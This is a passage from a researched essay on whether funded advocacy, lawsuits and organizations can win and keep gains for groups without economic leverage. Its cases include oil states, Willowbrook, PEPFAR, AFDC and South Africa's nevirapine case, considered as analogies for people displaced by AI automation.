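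Related research supports both explanations. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that, across countries, taxation is linked to accountability mainly when the taxes are direct, such as income tax. In their experiments in Uganda, hidden taxes gave people only a limited sense that the budget was theirs. In further experiments in Uganda and Ghana, *Owning It* found that people who felt more ownership of public money demanded more from the government, wherever the money came from. James and Uz (2022) told people in the United States about officials who had embezzled either income tax or oil tax revenue. Only high earners wanted a harsher response when the stolen money came from income tax.

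Kubinec and Milner (*Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, 2022) ran a survey experiment with 5,968 Algerians in 2019 during the Hirak, a protest movement that brought huge crowds onto the streets every Friday. They asked how much people had spent on petrol, taxis or taxed goods, then told some of them what they would have paid in Tunisia, a neighbouring democracy without Algeria's oil. Petrol that cost 100 dinars in Algeria would have cost 200 in Tunisia.

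The comparison raised people's ratings of the Algerian government by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. On average, it did not change their willingness to protest, but the richest respondents became nearly two points less willing, while the poorest became more willing. Kubinec and Milner think that poorer Algerians saw the benefits as going mainly to the rich and powerful. Kubinec and Milner did not register in advance their plan to compare rich and poor respondents, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on this result. They also recruited respondents through Facebook and measured intentions to protest rather than actual protest.

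The experiments make it plausible that a visible tax bill leads people to demand more from government, but the effect is modest, and people can care about oil money too. Where there is no such bill, funded organizers could do much to raise demand by publishing how much oil money the government receives, reminding people that it is theirs and bringing them to meetings. People who are missing out would be more receptive than those who are doing well.

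### Do rulers respond less?

Stronger demands help only if officials have a reason to meet them. Gadenne (2017) compared the effects of extra tax revenue and extra central government grants in Brazilian municipalities, and Martínez (2016) compared tax revenue with oil windfalls in Colombia. According to Sjursen's summary, the Brazilian grants did not improve public services at all, and in Colombia extra taxes improved them much more than oil windfalls did. Ross describes another Brazilian study, in which a 10% rise in federal transfers raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points.

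These studies cannot fully separate rulers' behavior from citizens' behavior, since a mayor may waste a grant because no voter is watching it. If so, a journalist or organizer who watched the grant could reduce the waste. But Ross also cites seven studies of local governments in democracies and partial democracies, including two on the United States, in which windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. An official who can win the next election by spending a windfall has less to fear from a well-informed complaint. Advocates would have to persuade people to vote against someone who is handing out benefits, or find a court or an outside ally that could penalize the official.

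### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska is an unusually clear case of a state whose voters pay it little tax. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, after oil began flowing from Prudhoe Bay, and it has no statewide sales tax. Employers still need Alaskans' work and the federal government still taxes it, but the state treasury gains little when a resident finds a job. Residents' influence over the state government therefore depends mostly on their votes.

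In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to invest at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has used some of the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The dividend gives people a strong sense that the oil money is theirs. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the earnings to balance its budget, 83% said no.

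The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to below $30 in early 2016, which left Alaska with a deficit of billions of dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. Residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,050, so a family of four lost roughly $4,000.

Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two Republican former senators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued. They argued that a formula in state law fixed the dividend and that the 1976 amendment allowed the state to pay it without a yearly vote. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found no exception for the dividend. It therefore has to compete with schools and other programmes for money every year,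 and the governor can veto it.

The dividend's defenders also used elections. Walker's cut had made him many enemies, and he withdrew from the 2018 race shortly before the vote. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and make up for earlier cuts, but the legislature would not provide the money. Halford and others formed a group called Permanent Fund Defenders to campaign for a constitutional guarantee, but by 2025 legislators had not put one to the voters. Since the ruling, the dividend has ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive. In 2025 it was $1,000, about the smallest ever after inflation. The formula still in state law would have paid more than three times as much.

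Alaskans demanded their dividend loudly, and politicians heard them. But voters also wanted schools, ferries and police, and the fund's earnings now pay for much of the state's budget. The state could have raised money through an income tax, which would have taken more from high earners. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 per person instead takes a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. The state House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate voted it down. This fits Morrison's finding that democracies with non-tax revenue tax the well-off less. Votes have probably kept the state from abolishing the dividend, though the state has still cut it.

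### Votes and institutions in Norway and Kuwait

Norway also has a large oil fund and competitive elections, but it pays no dividend. The government spends the fund's expected return, about 3% of its value a year, through the ordinary budget. Norwegians still pay substantial income and sales taxes, so they have a direct interest in how the government spends money. They also still do the country's work, and they built their institutions before they found oil. Nobody can tell which of these protections matters most, but oil income clearly does not force a democracy to stop answering to voters.

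Kuwait had weaker institutions when its oil wealth arrived. Its citizens pay no personal income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state. Yet it has had what Kubinec and Milner call the longest-lived parliament in the Arab world. Members could question ministers and press for benefits, and in 2013 they won relief from interest on some old consumer loans. Elections gave Kuwaitis some influence even though they contributed little to the treasury.

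But the ruling emir could take away that influence by dissolving the parliament. Emirs did so in 1976 and 1986 and governed for years without it. In May 2024 the current emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. In Alaska, Governor Walker could halve the dividend, but he could not dissolve the legislature, and voters could replace him at the next election.

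Kuwait also shows that useful work does not guarantee influence. Migrants make up around two-thirds of the population and do most of the private sector's work, but they cannot vote, employers can usually replace them, and the government can deport them. In Qatar, much of the pressure for labour reform came from abroad.

### How closely would an AI economy resemble an oil state?

People who lose their economic leverage to automation may have even less power than citizens of oil states, whose rulers still need people to guard them and run their offices. Algeria's protesters forced their president to step down in 2019, though the military and the elite around him stayed in power. Soldiers may refuse to fire on such crowds, a risk that rulers would avoid with the automated forces Kulveit and colleagues describe.

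Oil prices also fall, and a government that runs short of oil money may have to raise taxes or cut benefits, either of which can set off protests. Between 2010 and 2020, the oil price Algeria's government needed to balance its budget rose from under $80 a barrel to more than $120, and the government found it harder to keep buying support. If revenue from AI grew steadily instead, such shortfalls and protests might be less common.

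Other differences make the comparison less worrying, or at least less direct. Oil seems to have strengthened dictators only once their governments took control of the revenue. Private companies own most advanced AI, and Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can shift profits to countries with low taxes. A country without large AI companies might lose its income tax revenue and, unlike a rentier state, have little other money to replace it. The few countries with large AI companies might collect plenty of revenue, but their governments would depend on those companies, which would gain economic leverage.

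Morrison thinks that oil calms rich people in democracies because it reduces their taxes, but a tax on AI companies' profits would fall largely on rich shareholders and might make them more hostile to democracy, as Garfinkel fears. Irwin and colleagues prefer a "token tax", a surcharge on what people pay to use AI. If companies included it in their prices, few customers would notice it, and the research in Uganda suggests that such a tax would do little to make people feel that public money was theirs.

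The most encouraging difference is that many of the countries likely to collect large AI revenues are already rich democracies, where the evidence that oil does harm is mixed. But in oil states the harm appears with years of high revenue rather than with a sudden rise, so a few normal elections after AI money began to arrive would not show that democracy was safe.

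## What has paid advocacy won for people who had nothing to withhold?

Citizens of oil states pay their governments little tax, but most can still work and some can vote. Other people have had even less to bargain with. An American who had lived in a state institution since childhood could not hurt the state by refusing to work for it, and a Malawian with HIV cannot vote out an American president. Advocates still won large gains for both groups. They also won gains for poor mothers on American welfare, who had votes but very little economic leverage. A generation later, these mothers lost much of what had been won.

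### People with intellectual disabilities in American institutions

In the 1960s, American states kept nearly 200,000 people with intellectual disabilities in large public institutions. Doctors often advised parents to hand over a disabled child early, and many residents stayed for life. Some did unpaid work in the kitchens and laundries that they could not refuse. Willowbrook State School in New York City had room for 4,000 children and held more than 6,000 by 1965, according to Access Press, a Minnesota disability newspaper.

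Parents paid for the first advocates. They formed associations that collected dues, ran classes for children the schools had turned away, and lobbied state legislatures. Donors to civil liberties groups helped pay for later lawsuits, and from the mid-1970s the federal government was a major funder.

One of these groups was the Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children (PARC), whose name uses what was then the standard term. In 1971 it sued the state on behalf of fourteen families. Pennsylvania let schools refuse any child who had not reached a mental age of five by the start of first grade, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The state settled after PARC's expert witnesses testified, and in October 1971 the court approved a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. The decree required Pennsylvania to assess every child with an intellectual disability and find each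 one a school place, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *PARC v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*.

The Public Interest Law Center, which represented the families, says the decree became the basis of the Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975. Congress had found that American schools were excluding about a million disabled children entirely. More than seven million now receive special education. But the center soon had to sue Philadelphia's school district for failing to follow the new law.

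Lawyers had rarely challenged conditions inside the institutions. The ACLU's *Cleaning Up the Snake Pit* explains that parents or guardians had usually requested or agreed to a child's admission, so most people assumed there was no legal basis for a complaint. In 1972, the television reporter Geraldo Rivera filmed naked children lying on the floor at Willowbrook, many of them in their own faeces. The New York Civil Liberties Union recalls that a local newspaper had already exposed the conditions, but Rivera reached far more people. That March, the Union and the Legal Aid Society sued on behalf of all 5,400 residents.

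A federal judge ordered New York to hire more staff at Willowbrook and stop locking residents up alone while the case continued, according to Disability Justice's *The Closing of Willowbrook*. The two sides settled in April 1975. The judgment, which vLex (1975) reproduces, set up a panel to monitor the state's progress and required the state to open small homes in the community and sharply reduce Willowbrook's population. The ACLU describes years of further litigation before officials improved conditions and provided enough money. Willowbrook closed in September 1987, according to the State of Minnesota's *The 1970s*.

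The residents had powerful allies. Senator Robert Kennedy, whose sister had an intellectual disability, had called Willowbrook a snake pit after visiting in 1965. Hugh Carey, who became governor in January 1975, agreed to the settlement within four months. Federal judges could punish officials who disobeyed them. Through the health programme Medicaid, Congress had also begun to pay much of the cost of institutions that met federal standards, so a state that let conditions deteriorate risked losing money. Although the state did not need the residents, it needed their parents, who worked, voted and paid taxes.

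Nationally, the number of people in large state institutions for intellectual and developmental disabilities fell from about 195,000 in 1967 to fewer than 20,000 half a century later. Lawsuits can't explain all of the decline, which began before lawyers filed either case. States also had a financial reason to move people out after 1981, when Medicaid started paying for more care at home and in small group homes. But court orders gave officials deadlines that they might otherwise have avoided. A 1980 decree in Minnesota, for example, gave the state seven years to reduce its institutions' population to 1,850. Staff at the institutions went on strike the following year, which made it harder to provide adequate care, according to the State of Minnesota's history of the period. Residents had no work to withhold, but they could use the court order to put pressure on the state.

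After the New York scandal, Congress also created a lasting source of paid advocates, the Protection and Advocacy agencies, which now operate in every state. Federal law lets their staff enter institutions, speak to residents and, in many cases, read residents' records. The agencies can investigate abuse and sue the state. A resident who has no family and may be unable to write a letter therefore has some chance of reaching a lawyer.

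Most of these agencies could not survive for long without federal money. The head of their national association told Bangor Daily News (2025), in *As the ADA turns 35, groups fighting for disability rights could see their federal dollars slashed*, that most of them probably get at least 85% of their funding from the federal government. The agencies in Kansas and Iowa get all of their funding from it. ABA Journal's *Federal budgets would further hit access to disability lawyers, advocates say* reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting the grants from $148 million to $69 million for fiscal year 2026. An agency that relied on the grants for 85% of its budget would have lost about 45% of it if the cut had been spread evenly. Many disability lawyers were leaving the Justice Department at the same time, so the agencies would have had more work.

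Congress refused, and the spending law that the president signed on 3 February 2026 kept the agencies' funding unchanged, according to TASH's *Washington Update* (2026), a disability group's newsletter. The National Disability Rights Network's *What's Going On With Disability Programs in the President's Budget?* (2026) reports that two months later the administration asked for new cuts for fiscal 2027, including a 65% cut to the agencies' programme for people with mental illness. The move out of institutions has lasted for decades and would be expensive to reverse, because most of the old buildings have closed. The advocates' funding is less secure because they have to win it again every year.

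### HIV patients in poor countries

In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that nearly 30 million Africans had HIV and that only 50,000 were getting the medicine they needed. Drug combinations had kept people with HIV alive in rich countries since the mid-1990s, but at first they cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. Charles Holmes, a doctor who worked in Malawi during those years, told Michigan Public (2025) that he saw people in their late teens and twenties dying in hospitals there every day. Malawians with HIV didn't pay American taxes or vote in American elections. The US government had some reason to worry that the epidemic would destabilize whole countries, but it could easily have ignored the patients themselves.

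Foundations, churches and wealthy donors paid for much of the campaign to help them. Health GAP, an activist group founded in 1999, pressed for cheaper medicines and protested against politicians who blocked this effort. DATA, which the singer Bono co-founded in 2002 with money from donors including the Gates Foundation and the investor George Soros, put much of its effort into persuading Republicans. Evangelical aid workers made the same case to conservative Christians. Senator Jesse Helms, who had long opposed foreign aid and AIDS spending, said in 2002 that he was ashamed of having done so little. By then an Indian company had offered to supply the drugs for about $350 per patient a year, and South African patients were winning access to treatment in their own courts.

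Bush asked for $15 billion over five years, and Congress approved the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) within four months. How much credit the campaigners deserve is hard to say. Bush's aides drew up the plan in secret, and he seems to have believed in it for its own sake. But he also relied on evangelical voters, and the campaign had made them more likely to welcome a large AIDS programme.

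By 2025 PEPFAR had spent more than $120 billion in over 50 countries and, by its own estimate, saved 26 million lives, at about $4,600 per life. The estimate depends on a guess about how many people would have died without PEPFAR, and on how much credit should go to patients' own governments and other donors. Even if PEPFAR saved half as many lives, few government programmes would have done as much good. In 2024 it provided medicine for 20.6 million people and supported more than 342,000 health workers, according to ABC 17 News.

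President Trump ordered a review of foreign aid on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and his administration then stopped work already under way. The Spokesman-Review reports that officials initially told organizations abroad not to hand out HIV drugs already in local clinics. According to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), by the health research organization KFF, a waiver on 1 February allowed treatment to resume, along with testing and care to stop mothers passing the virus to their babies. The waiver did not cover most prevention. Only pregnant and breastfeeding women could receive PrEP, the medicine that protects people who don't have HIV, and everyone else lost access even if they were already taking it.

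The administration then dissolved USAID, the agency that had handled 60% of PEPFAR's direct aid to other countries. KFF identified 379 USAID health awards that included HIV work and found that the administration had terminated 71% of them. Organizations that depended on the money sued. A judge ordered the government to pay for work they had completed by 13 February but did not stop it from cancelling awards, so the law gave almost no protection to patients who needed more medication.

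Congress continued to support PEPFAR. In July 2025 it left the programme out of a package of aid cuts, and it later voted $4.8 billion for fiscal 2026, slightly less than the $4.9 billion of 2024. It also voted $1.25 billion for the Global Fund, an international body that fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, down from $1.65 billion. But the money Congress votes may not reach clinics. Health GAP's *Deadly Slowdown* (2026) accuses the administration of using several tactics to get around Congress's decisions. Health GAP is an interested party, but KFF also describes cancelled awards and delayed payments.

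Results for patients since then have been mixed. KFF's analysis of data from late 2025 found that the total number of people on treatment was stable. However, fewer people were starting treatment, which could lead to more deaths later. New PrEP prescriptions in five badly affected countries fell by 13% to 66% in the first nine months of 2025 compared with the same period in 2024. A survey of almost 170 organizations in 46 countries found that more than 1,700 HIV service sites had closed entirely after PEPFAR payments stopped or arrived late. Almost none of the organizations that lost money found another source.

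The administration is still working on HIV. It is negotiating agreements under which most countries would eventually pay for their own programmes, and it plans to help provide a long-acting form of PrEP to as many as two million people by 2028. Some countries could probably afford to take over more of the cost if they had time to prepare, but the stop-work order gave them no time. Four Congresses had renewed PEPFAR with support from both parties, yet a new president was able to interrupt treatment within days.

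### Mothers on American welfare

From 1935 to 1996, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American cash benefit for poor families with children. In 1960 it supported only 745,000 families, most of them headed by women. Over the previous two decades, farm machinery and falling demand for labour had pushed many black families out of southern agriculture and into northern cities, where they often found no work. *Poor People's Movements* (Piven and Cloward, 1977) cites 1960 jobless rates of 24% to 36% among black men in some almost entirely black neighbourhoods of Chicago, Los Angeles and Baltimore. Of the three groups, these families most resembled people whom automation might displace.

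The National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO) grew out of an office that George Wiley, a chemist and civil rights organizer, opened in Washington in May 1966. He had about $15,000, in equal parts from a family foundation, a wealthy donor and his own savings. Churches paid some local organizers. The federal government was a much larger sponsor, because its new antipoverty programmes employed thousands of community workers and many lawyers, whose clients mostly needed money.

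These advocates sought benefits the law already promised. Community workers handed out tens of thousands of guides to welfare rules and helped families apply. Lawyers persuaded courts to strike down rules that denied aid to newcomers to a state or to mothers with a man in the house. NWRO's local groups concentrated on one-off grants for things like winter coats, beds and refrigerators. New York City was supposed to provide these to families who lacked them, but in October 1965 it spent an average of $2.50 per recipient on heavy clothing and $1.80 on household furnishings. Mothers went to welfare offices in groups to demand the grants, and some families received as much as $1,000.

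Politicians had reasons to give way. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson needed support from black voters in northern cities, and local officials feared riots. There were 21 major riots in 1966 and 83 in 1967. In Boston, police beat mothers holding a sit-in at the welfare department, and three days of rioting followed. Piven and Cloward also cite a comparison in which welfare budgets rose more the following year in 23 cities that had riots than in 20 cities of similar size that did not. They concede that no data directly link riots to AFDC.

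AFDC applications rose from 588,000 in 1960 to 1,088,000 in 1968, and the share that officials approved rose from 55% to 70%. The number approved each year therefore rose from about 323,000 to 762,000. At the 1960 approval rate, officials would have approved about 598,000 applications in 1968, so a little over 60% of the increase came from more people applying and the rest from the higher approval rate. By 1972 AFDC supported three million families, four times as many as in 1960, and paid them $6 billion a year.

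NWRO itself did not win most of this. *Revisiting the National Welfare Rights Organization* (Toney, 2000) puts its peak membership at about 22,000 families in 1969, less than 2% of the families on AFDC. Its campaigns for special grants obtained hundreds of millions of dollars, but many members left once they had received a grant, and several states then abolished the grants. In 1969, President Nixon proposed a national minimum income for families. NWRO opposed it as far too low, and the plan failed in the Senate. NWRO closed in 1975.

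AFDC lasted another 21 years, though inflation reduced the value of its payments in most states. In 1996 a Republican Congress and President Clinton, a Democrat, replaced it with fixed grants to the states. Families who met the conditions no longer had a legal right to aid, and most adults could receive federally funded help for no more than five years in their lives. About 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash aid in 1996, but by 2020 only about 21 did. The mothers could still vote and NWRO's court victories still stood, but neither stopped Congress from abolishing the programme.

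### Disruption or outside support?

Piven and Cloward had helped to plan the welfare campaign, and NWRO did not follow their advice. They had found that for every family on AFDC at least one other qualified but received nothing. In The Nation's *The Weight of the Poor*, an article they published in 1966, they proposed to enrol as many of these families as possible. They expected the plan to work in four steps:

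1. Hundreds of thousands of new claims would overwhelm welfare offices and strain city and state budgets.
2. The cost would divide the groups that Democrats relied on in the big cities, namely middle-class whites, white workers and the minority poor.
3. Mayors and governors would demand that Washington take over the cost.
4. Democrats in Washington would create a national minimum income to keep their coalition together.

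The plan relied on third-party leverage, since mayors and governors might make Congress listen when poor families couldn't. The plan also gave people with nothing to withhold a way to hurt the state, by all claiming what it already owed them. In the exit-voice game, that would raise p, the penalty for ignoring them.

NWRO's organizers wanted a permanent membership organization instead. They objected that the poor could start a crisis but could not control how it ended, and that the plan amounted to "create a crisis and pray." Their fear was reasonable. Welfare rolls surged and northern politicians called for federal action, but Congress never passed the minimum income for families, and the backlash against welfare lasted for decades.

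Piven and Cloward concluded from this experience and three other American movements that "mass defiance" had won the concessions of the 1930s and 1960s. They thought formal organizations had tended to hinder that defiance, because leaders spent their time recruiting members and became friendly with officials, and the members became less disruptive. They did not oppose paying advocates, though. They wanted a network of organizers, including clergy, students and antipoverty workers, who would encourage people to make claims instead of signing them up as members.

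Massad, in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, disputes Piven and Cloward's history. They counted a 1933 law that recognized workers' right to organize as a concession to disruption, but Massad points out that there were very few strikes at the time. Roach and Roach (1978), in *Mobilizing the Poor*, also doubt that poor people can get far by mobilizing on their own, and they examine NWRO's failure closely.

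The best-known alternative is that outsiders decide the result. *Insurgency of the Powerless* (Jenkins and Perrow, 1977) compared two attempts to organize Californian farm workers. The National Farm Labor Union tried from the late 1940s and failed. Growers could break its strikes by bringing in Mexican workers under a government programme. The United Farm Workers, which began its grape strike in 1965, won contracts with most table-grape growers in 1970. Farm workers were poor and angry in both periods, but Jenkins and Perrow found that the later union had far more help from other unions, churches and liberal groups, and that the government was less firmly on the growers' side. Millions of shoppers refused to buy grapes, so growers lost sales even when they could replace the strikers.

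Their study has the advantage of including a failure. But the government had ended the programme for Mexican workers in 1964, which made strikers harder to replace, so outside support wasn't the only change. Jenkins and Perrow also measured support through *New York Times* coverage, which may have missed backing that reporters didn't notice. And the workers had to organize before anyone could join them. *Farm Workers' Struggle*, Garrow's review of Jenkins's later book, describes a strategy that combined local organizing with national appeals for help.

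In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) later agreed with Piven and Cloward that disruption works and does not require a formal organization, but he did not accept that formal organizations always prevent it.

The disability and HIV campaigns fit the argument about outside support better. Willowbrook's residents did not riot, and African patients did not disrupt the US Congress. American AIDS activists staged disruptive protests, but Bush had more to gain from pleasing evangelicals than from calming the activists. Piven and Cloward's argument works best for groups who live in the country they want to change and can disrupt its routines. People without jobs might be able to do that, but a government with the automated police and soldiers that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fear riots less than the mayors of 1967 did.

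### Why did some gains last longer than others?

In all three cases, advocates succeeded when powerful people had their own reasons to help, and the gains tended to last as long as those reasons did. Disabled children are born to rich and poor families and to supporters of both parties, so there are always new parents to defend special education. Frightened mayors helped welfare recipients for only a few years. PEPFAR still has supporters in Congress, but a president who disagreed with them controlled the payments.

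Whether the public thinks people deserve help also matters. In 1972, the year that Nixon's plan for families finally failed, Congress created a guaranteed income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. Voters did not expect these groups to work, but many expected mothers on AFDC to, and racial hostility made AFDC easier to attack. Mass automation might weaken the objection that recipients should work, because it would make little sense to tell people to find jobs that no longer existed. Piven and Cloward also argue that officials had kept welfare scarce partly to ensure a supply of cheap labour. Employers who used machines would no longer need that labour.

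PEPFAR, however, took less than a tenth of one percent of the federal budget in 2024, and AFDC payments in 1972 were about half of one percent of the US economy. Replacing the wages of most working people would cost many times more, and those who had to pay would have much more reason to resist. But so many people without work would also be a large part of the electorate, like pensioners and unlike AFDC families, which would give them political influence as long as elections still counted.

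### Campaigns that failed are harder to find

These cases show that advocacy sometimes works for people without economic leverage, but not how often, because people mostly remember the campaigns that changed something. The plaintiffs' lawyers and their organizations also wrote much of the history of PARC and Willowbrook, and they are unlikely to understate what the lawsuits achieved.

There have also been failures. The Workers' Alliance of America, which organized unemployed people in the 1930s, couldn't even keep their relief payments coming, according to Piven and Cloward. They also mention several attempts to organize the northern urban poor in the 1960s that never reached NWRO's size. When PEPFAR began, pneumonia was killing roughly two million young children a year, but no government launched a comparable programme against it. Those children had no more economic leverage than HIV patients,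 and no similar movement of patients, activists and churches spoke for them.

Sponsors make the problem worse because they prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a funded group's good prospects may explain both its funding and its victory. A fairer test would list groups that lack leverage before anyone knew the results, then compare those that got paid advocates with those that did not. For modest goals, such as helping people claim benefits they are owed, a foundation could go further and assign organizers to neighbourhoods by lottery. A lottery would not work for something like PEPFAR, which depended on one president's decision.

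## How far can lawyers protect people who have little other power?

Judges are supposed to apply the law whether or not the person suing has anything to offer the government. This makes lawsuits attractive to sponsors of people without economic leverage, and the PARC and Willowbrook cases show that such lawsuits can work. But lawyers need a law to enforce and other people to carry out the judge's orders.

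### What a litigation budget buys

The long campaign against segregated schools in the American South shows where the money goes. The civil rights organization NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund ran the campaign largely on donations. The work had five stages:

1. Lawyers find claimants. American courts generally hear only people whom a rule has actually harmed, so lawyers must find such people and persuade them to sue. Harry and Eliza Briggs of Clarendon County, South Carolina, both lost their jobs after putting their names to a school case. A sponsor can pay the lawyers, but the claimants still run this risk.
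2. They build a record of documents, statistics and expert testimony. In Clarendon County they could show that officials spent $179 a year on each white pupil and $43 on each black one.
3. They bring repeated test cases. The NAACP's lawyers started in the 1930s with law schools and graduate programmes, where integration affected few white families. They used each victory to support the next case, until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.
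4. They win an order that tells the defendant to do something, stop doing something or pay.
5. They monitor the defendant for years and go back to court if it disobeys. Eighteen years after *Brown*, *It's Not Over in the South* described what monitors had found in southern city schools, partly from confidential sources inside government and the school systems. There were problems in even the best districts.

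Money matters a great deal in the third stage. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that governments and large companies go to court repeatedly, so they can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. A family that sues once will sensibly take a good settlement, but a funded organization can plan for the next ten cases and accept losing some of them.

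Courts depend on others to carry out their orders, because judges have no police force and no power to raise taxes. To desegregate schools in the South, school officials had to admit Black children and legislators had to pay for buses. If they refused, the president had to decide whether to use force, as Eisenhower did when he sent soldiers to Little Rock in 1957. A judge can fine or jail officials who disobey, but someone still has to collect the fine or make the arrest. An order that a private company pay money is easier to enforce, because the company's bank will normally obey the court.

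### Do funded lawyers change what happens?

In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), Epp compared the United States, Britain, Canada and India to explain why high courts in some countries came to hear many more cases about individual rights. In the United States, such cases rose from less than a tenth of the Supreme Court's decisions in the 1930s to almost 70% by the late 1960s. Epp attributed the growth to a "support structure" of advocacy groups, lawyers willing to take rights cases, and money to pay for them, some of it from governments.

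India had a constitutional list of rights and, by the late 1970s, judges eager to enforce it. But few Indian organizations could pay for a long series of cases, and Epp found that rights expanded only weakly there. In Canada, legal aid and advocacy groups were growing and the Supreme Court was hearing more rights cases before the country adopted its Charter of Rights in 1982.

This is good evidence that funding affects which cases reach the top courts. But Epp studied only four countries, and donors may prefer to fund lawsuits where judges already seem sympathetic. He also measured what courts heard and decided, which may differ from what people received.

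In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg reports that only 1.2% of black children in the eleven southern states attended school with any white children in 1963–64, almost a decade after *Brown*. That share rose to 32% by 1968–69 and 91.3% by 1972–73. *Desegregation and Resegregation in the Public Schools* cites a similar estimate for the first decade, that 99% of black children in the South were still in one-race schools ten years after the ruling.

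Rosenberg credits Congress and the executive with most of this change. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased the money they stood to lose. Southern officials could ignore black parents, many of whom could not vote, but they needed federal grants, so the federal government had leverage that the parents lacked. Rosenberg concludes that courts rarely produce major social change alone, and that they do better when other parts of government support them and officials gain by complying or lose by refusing.

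The Los Angeles Times' *Segregation in U.S. Schools on Rise, Study Finds* describes a study that also fits his account. According to the study, black students made their main gains from 1966 to 1972, mostly in the South, the only region where the federal government made a serious effort at enforcement. Those gains lasted about two decades with little erosion.

But court orders probably caused much of the desegregation between 1968–69 and 1970–71, when the share of black children at school with white children rose from 32% to 86%. The Supreme Court had just told school districts to stop delaying, and the Nixon administration was less willing than its predecessor to cut off funds. *Brown* may also have made the 1964 law easier to pass, though Rosenberg found little evidence for this.

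Michael McCann replied that counting compliance misses much of what lawsuits do. His *Rights at Work* (1994) examined the campaign to raise pay in jobs held mostly by women, such as nursing and clerical work. American judges largely rejected the campaign's legal theory, but the suits attracted publicity, helped organizers recruit and worried employers into negotiating. In Washington State, a public employees' union won its suit in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, but the state agreed to raises worth about $100 million.

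McCann offers strong evidence of how lawsuits help a movement that already has other sources of power. The state needed its nurses and clerks, and they had a union. People without jobs who used a lawsuit to build a movement would have to turn its members into voters or find allies with some leverage over the defendant. More recent campaigns seem to reflect part of this argument. Cummings (2018) finds that they put more emphasis than older ones on lawyers' accountability to the people they represent, and on combining lawsuits with other kinds of advocacy.

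### Why rights that belong to organizations do better

If enforcement depends on somebody watching for violations, rights should be better protected when their holders already have an organization to do this. Chilton and Versteeg tested this idea on six political rights in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). They call the rights to unionize and to form political parties "organizational" because people need an organization to exercise them. Freedom from torture is an "individual" right, since a prisoner holds it alone and may have nobody to defend it. In their later book, they also treat freedom of religion as organizational. In a review of that book, Linos calls unions, parties and religious groups "built-in advocates".

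*Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights* describes how Versteeg read and coded every national constitution in force in 1946 and every later amendment or replacement. Versteeg and a co-author then compared what constitutions promised with how governments behaved. A simple comparison could mislead, because a government that already respects unions may be more likely to write union rights into its constitution. The 2016 study therefore used a statistical method that accounts for countries' underlying preferences about rights.

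In *How constitutional rights matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg found that across 186 countries, organizational rights were associated with better protection in practice and individual rights were not. This finding doesn't show how many people were protected, because researchers usually rate governments' respect for a right on scales with only a few steps. A clear statistical difference can correspond to anything from fewer arrests to a change in the law. Chilton and Versteeg also ran survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and did case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. These help show how organizations resist, but we can't tell from five chosen countries how often they succeed.

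Unions can strike and parties can take votes from a government, so the rights that did well may have done so partly because their defenders had leverage. A foundation that pays for an office of welfare lawyers creates an organization, but not one with members who can strike. Religious groups are a closer comparison because they can rarely hurt the economy. But they have members, buildings and money of their own, and they keep meeting whether or not anyone threatens their rights.

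Adding new rights alone could backfire. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (2025), Chilton and Versteeg argue that a long list of rights gives governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike, which can erode protection. They draw on a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile and on data from many countries between 1946 and 2018. People who want a constitutional right to an income in an automated economy would therefore be wise to plan and fund an organization to defend it.

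### How South African patients got HIV medicine

The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) is one of the best examples of an organization enforcing a right held by individuals. Zackie Achmat and other activists founded it in South Africa in December 1998, and many of its members were poor and unemployed. Foreign charities and foundations funded most of its work, but it refused money from drug companies. The Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law firm that also relied on donations, represented it in court.

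About 70,000 South African babies a year were then catching HIV from their mothers. A single dose of the drug nevirapine for the mother and another for the baby cut the risk of infection by almost half. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years. But the government limited nevirapine to two pilot sites in each province, saying it needed to study the drug's safety and the practical difficulties. Doctors at other public hospitals could not give the drug to patients who needed it. President Thabo Mbeki had also publicly questioned whether HIV caused AIDS.

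TAC sued the government in August 2001. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and requires the government to take reasonable steps towards providing it within its available resources. TAC's lawyers submitted evidence from doctors, nurses and patients. The government could not easily argue that it lacked the resources, because the drug was free and hospitals had the staff to give it. In July 2002, the Constitutional Court unanimously ordered the government to lift the restriction and make nevirapine available in public hospitals and clinics where doctors thought it necessary.

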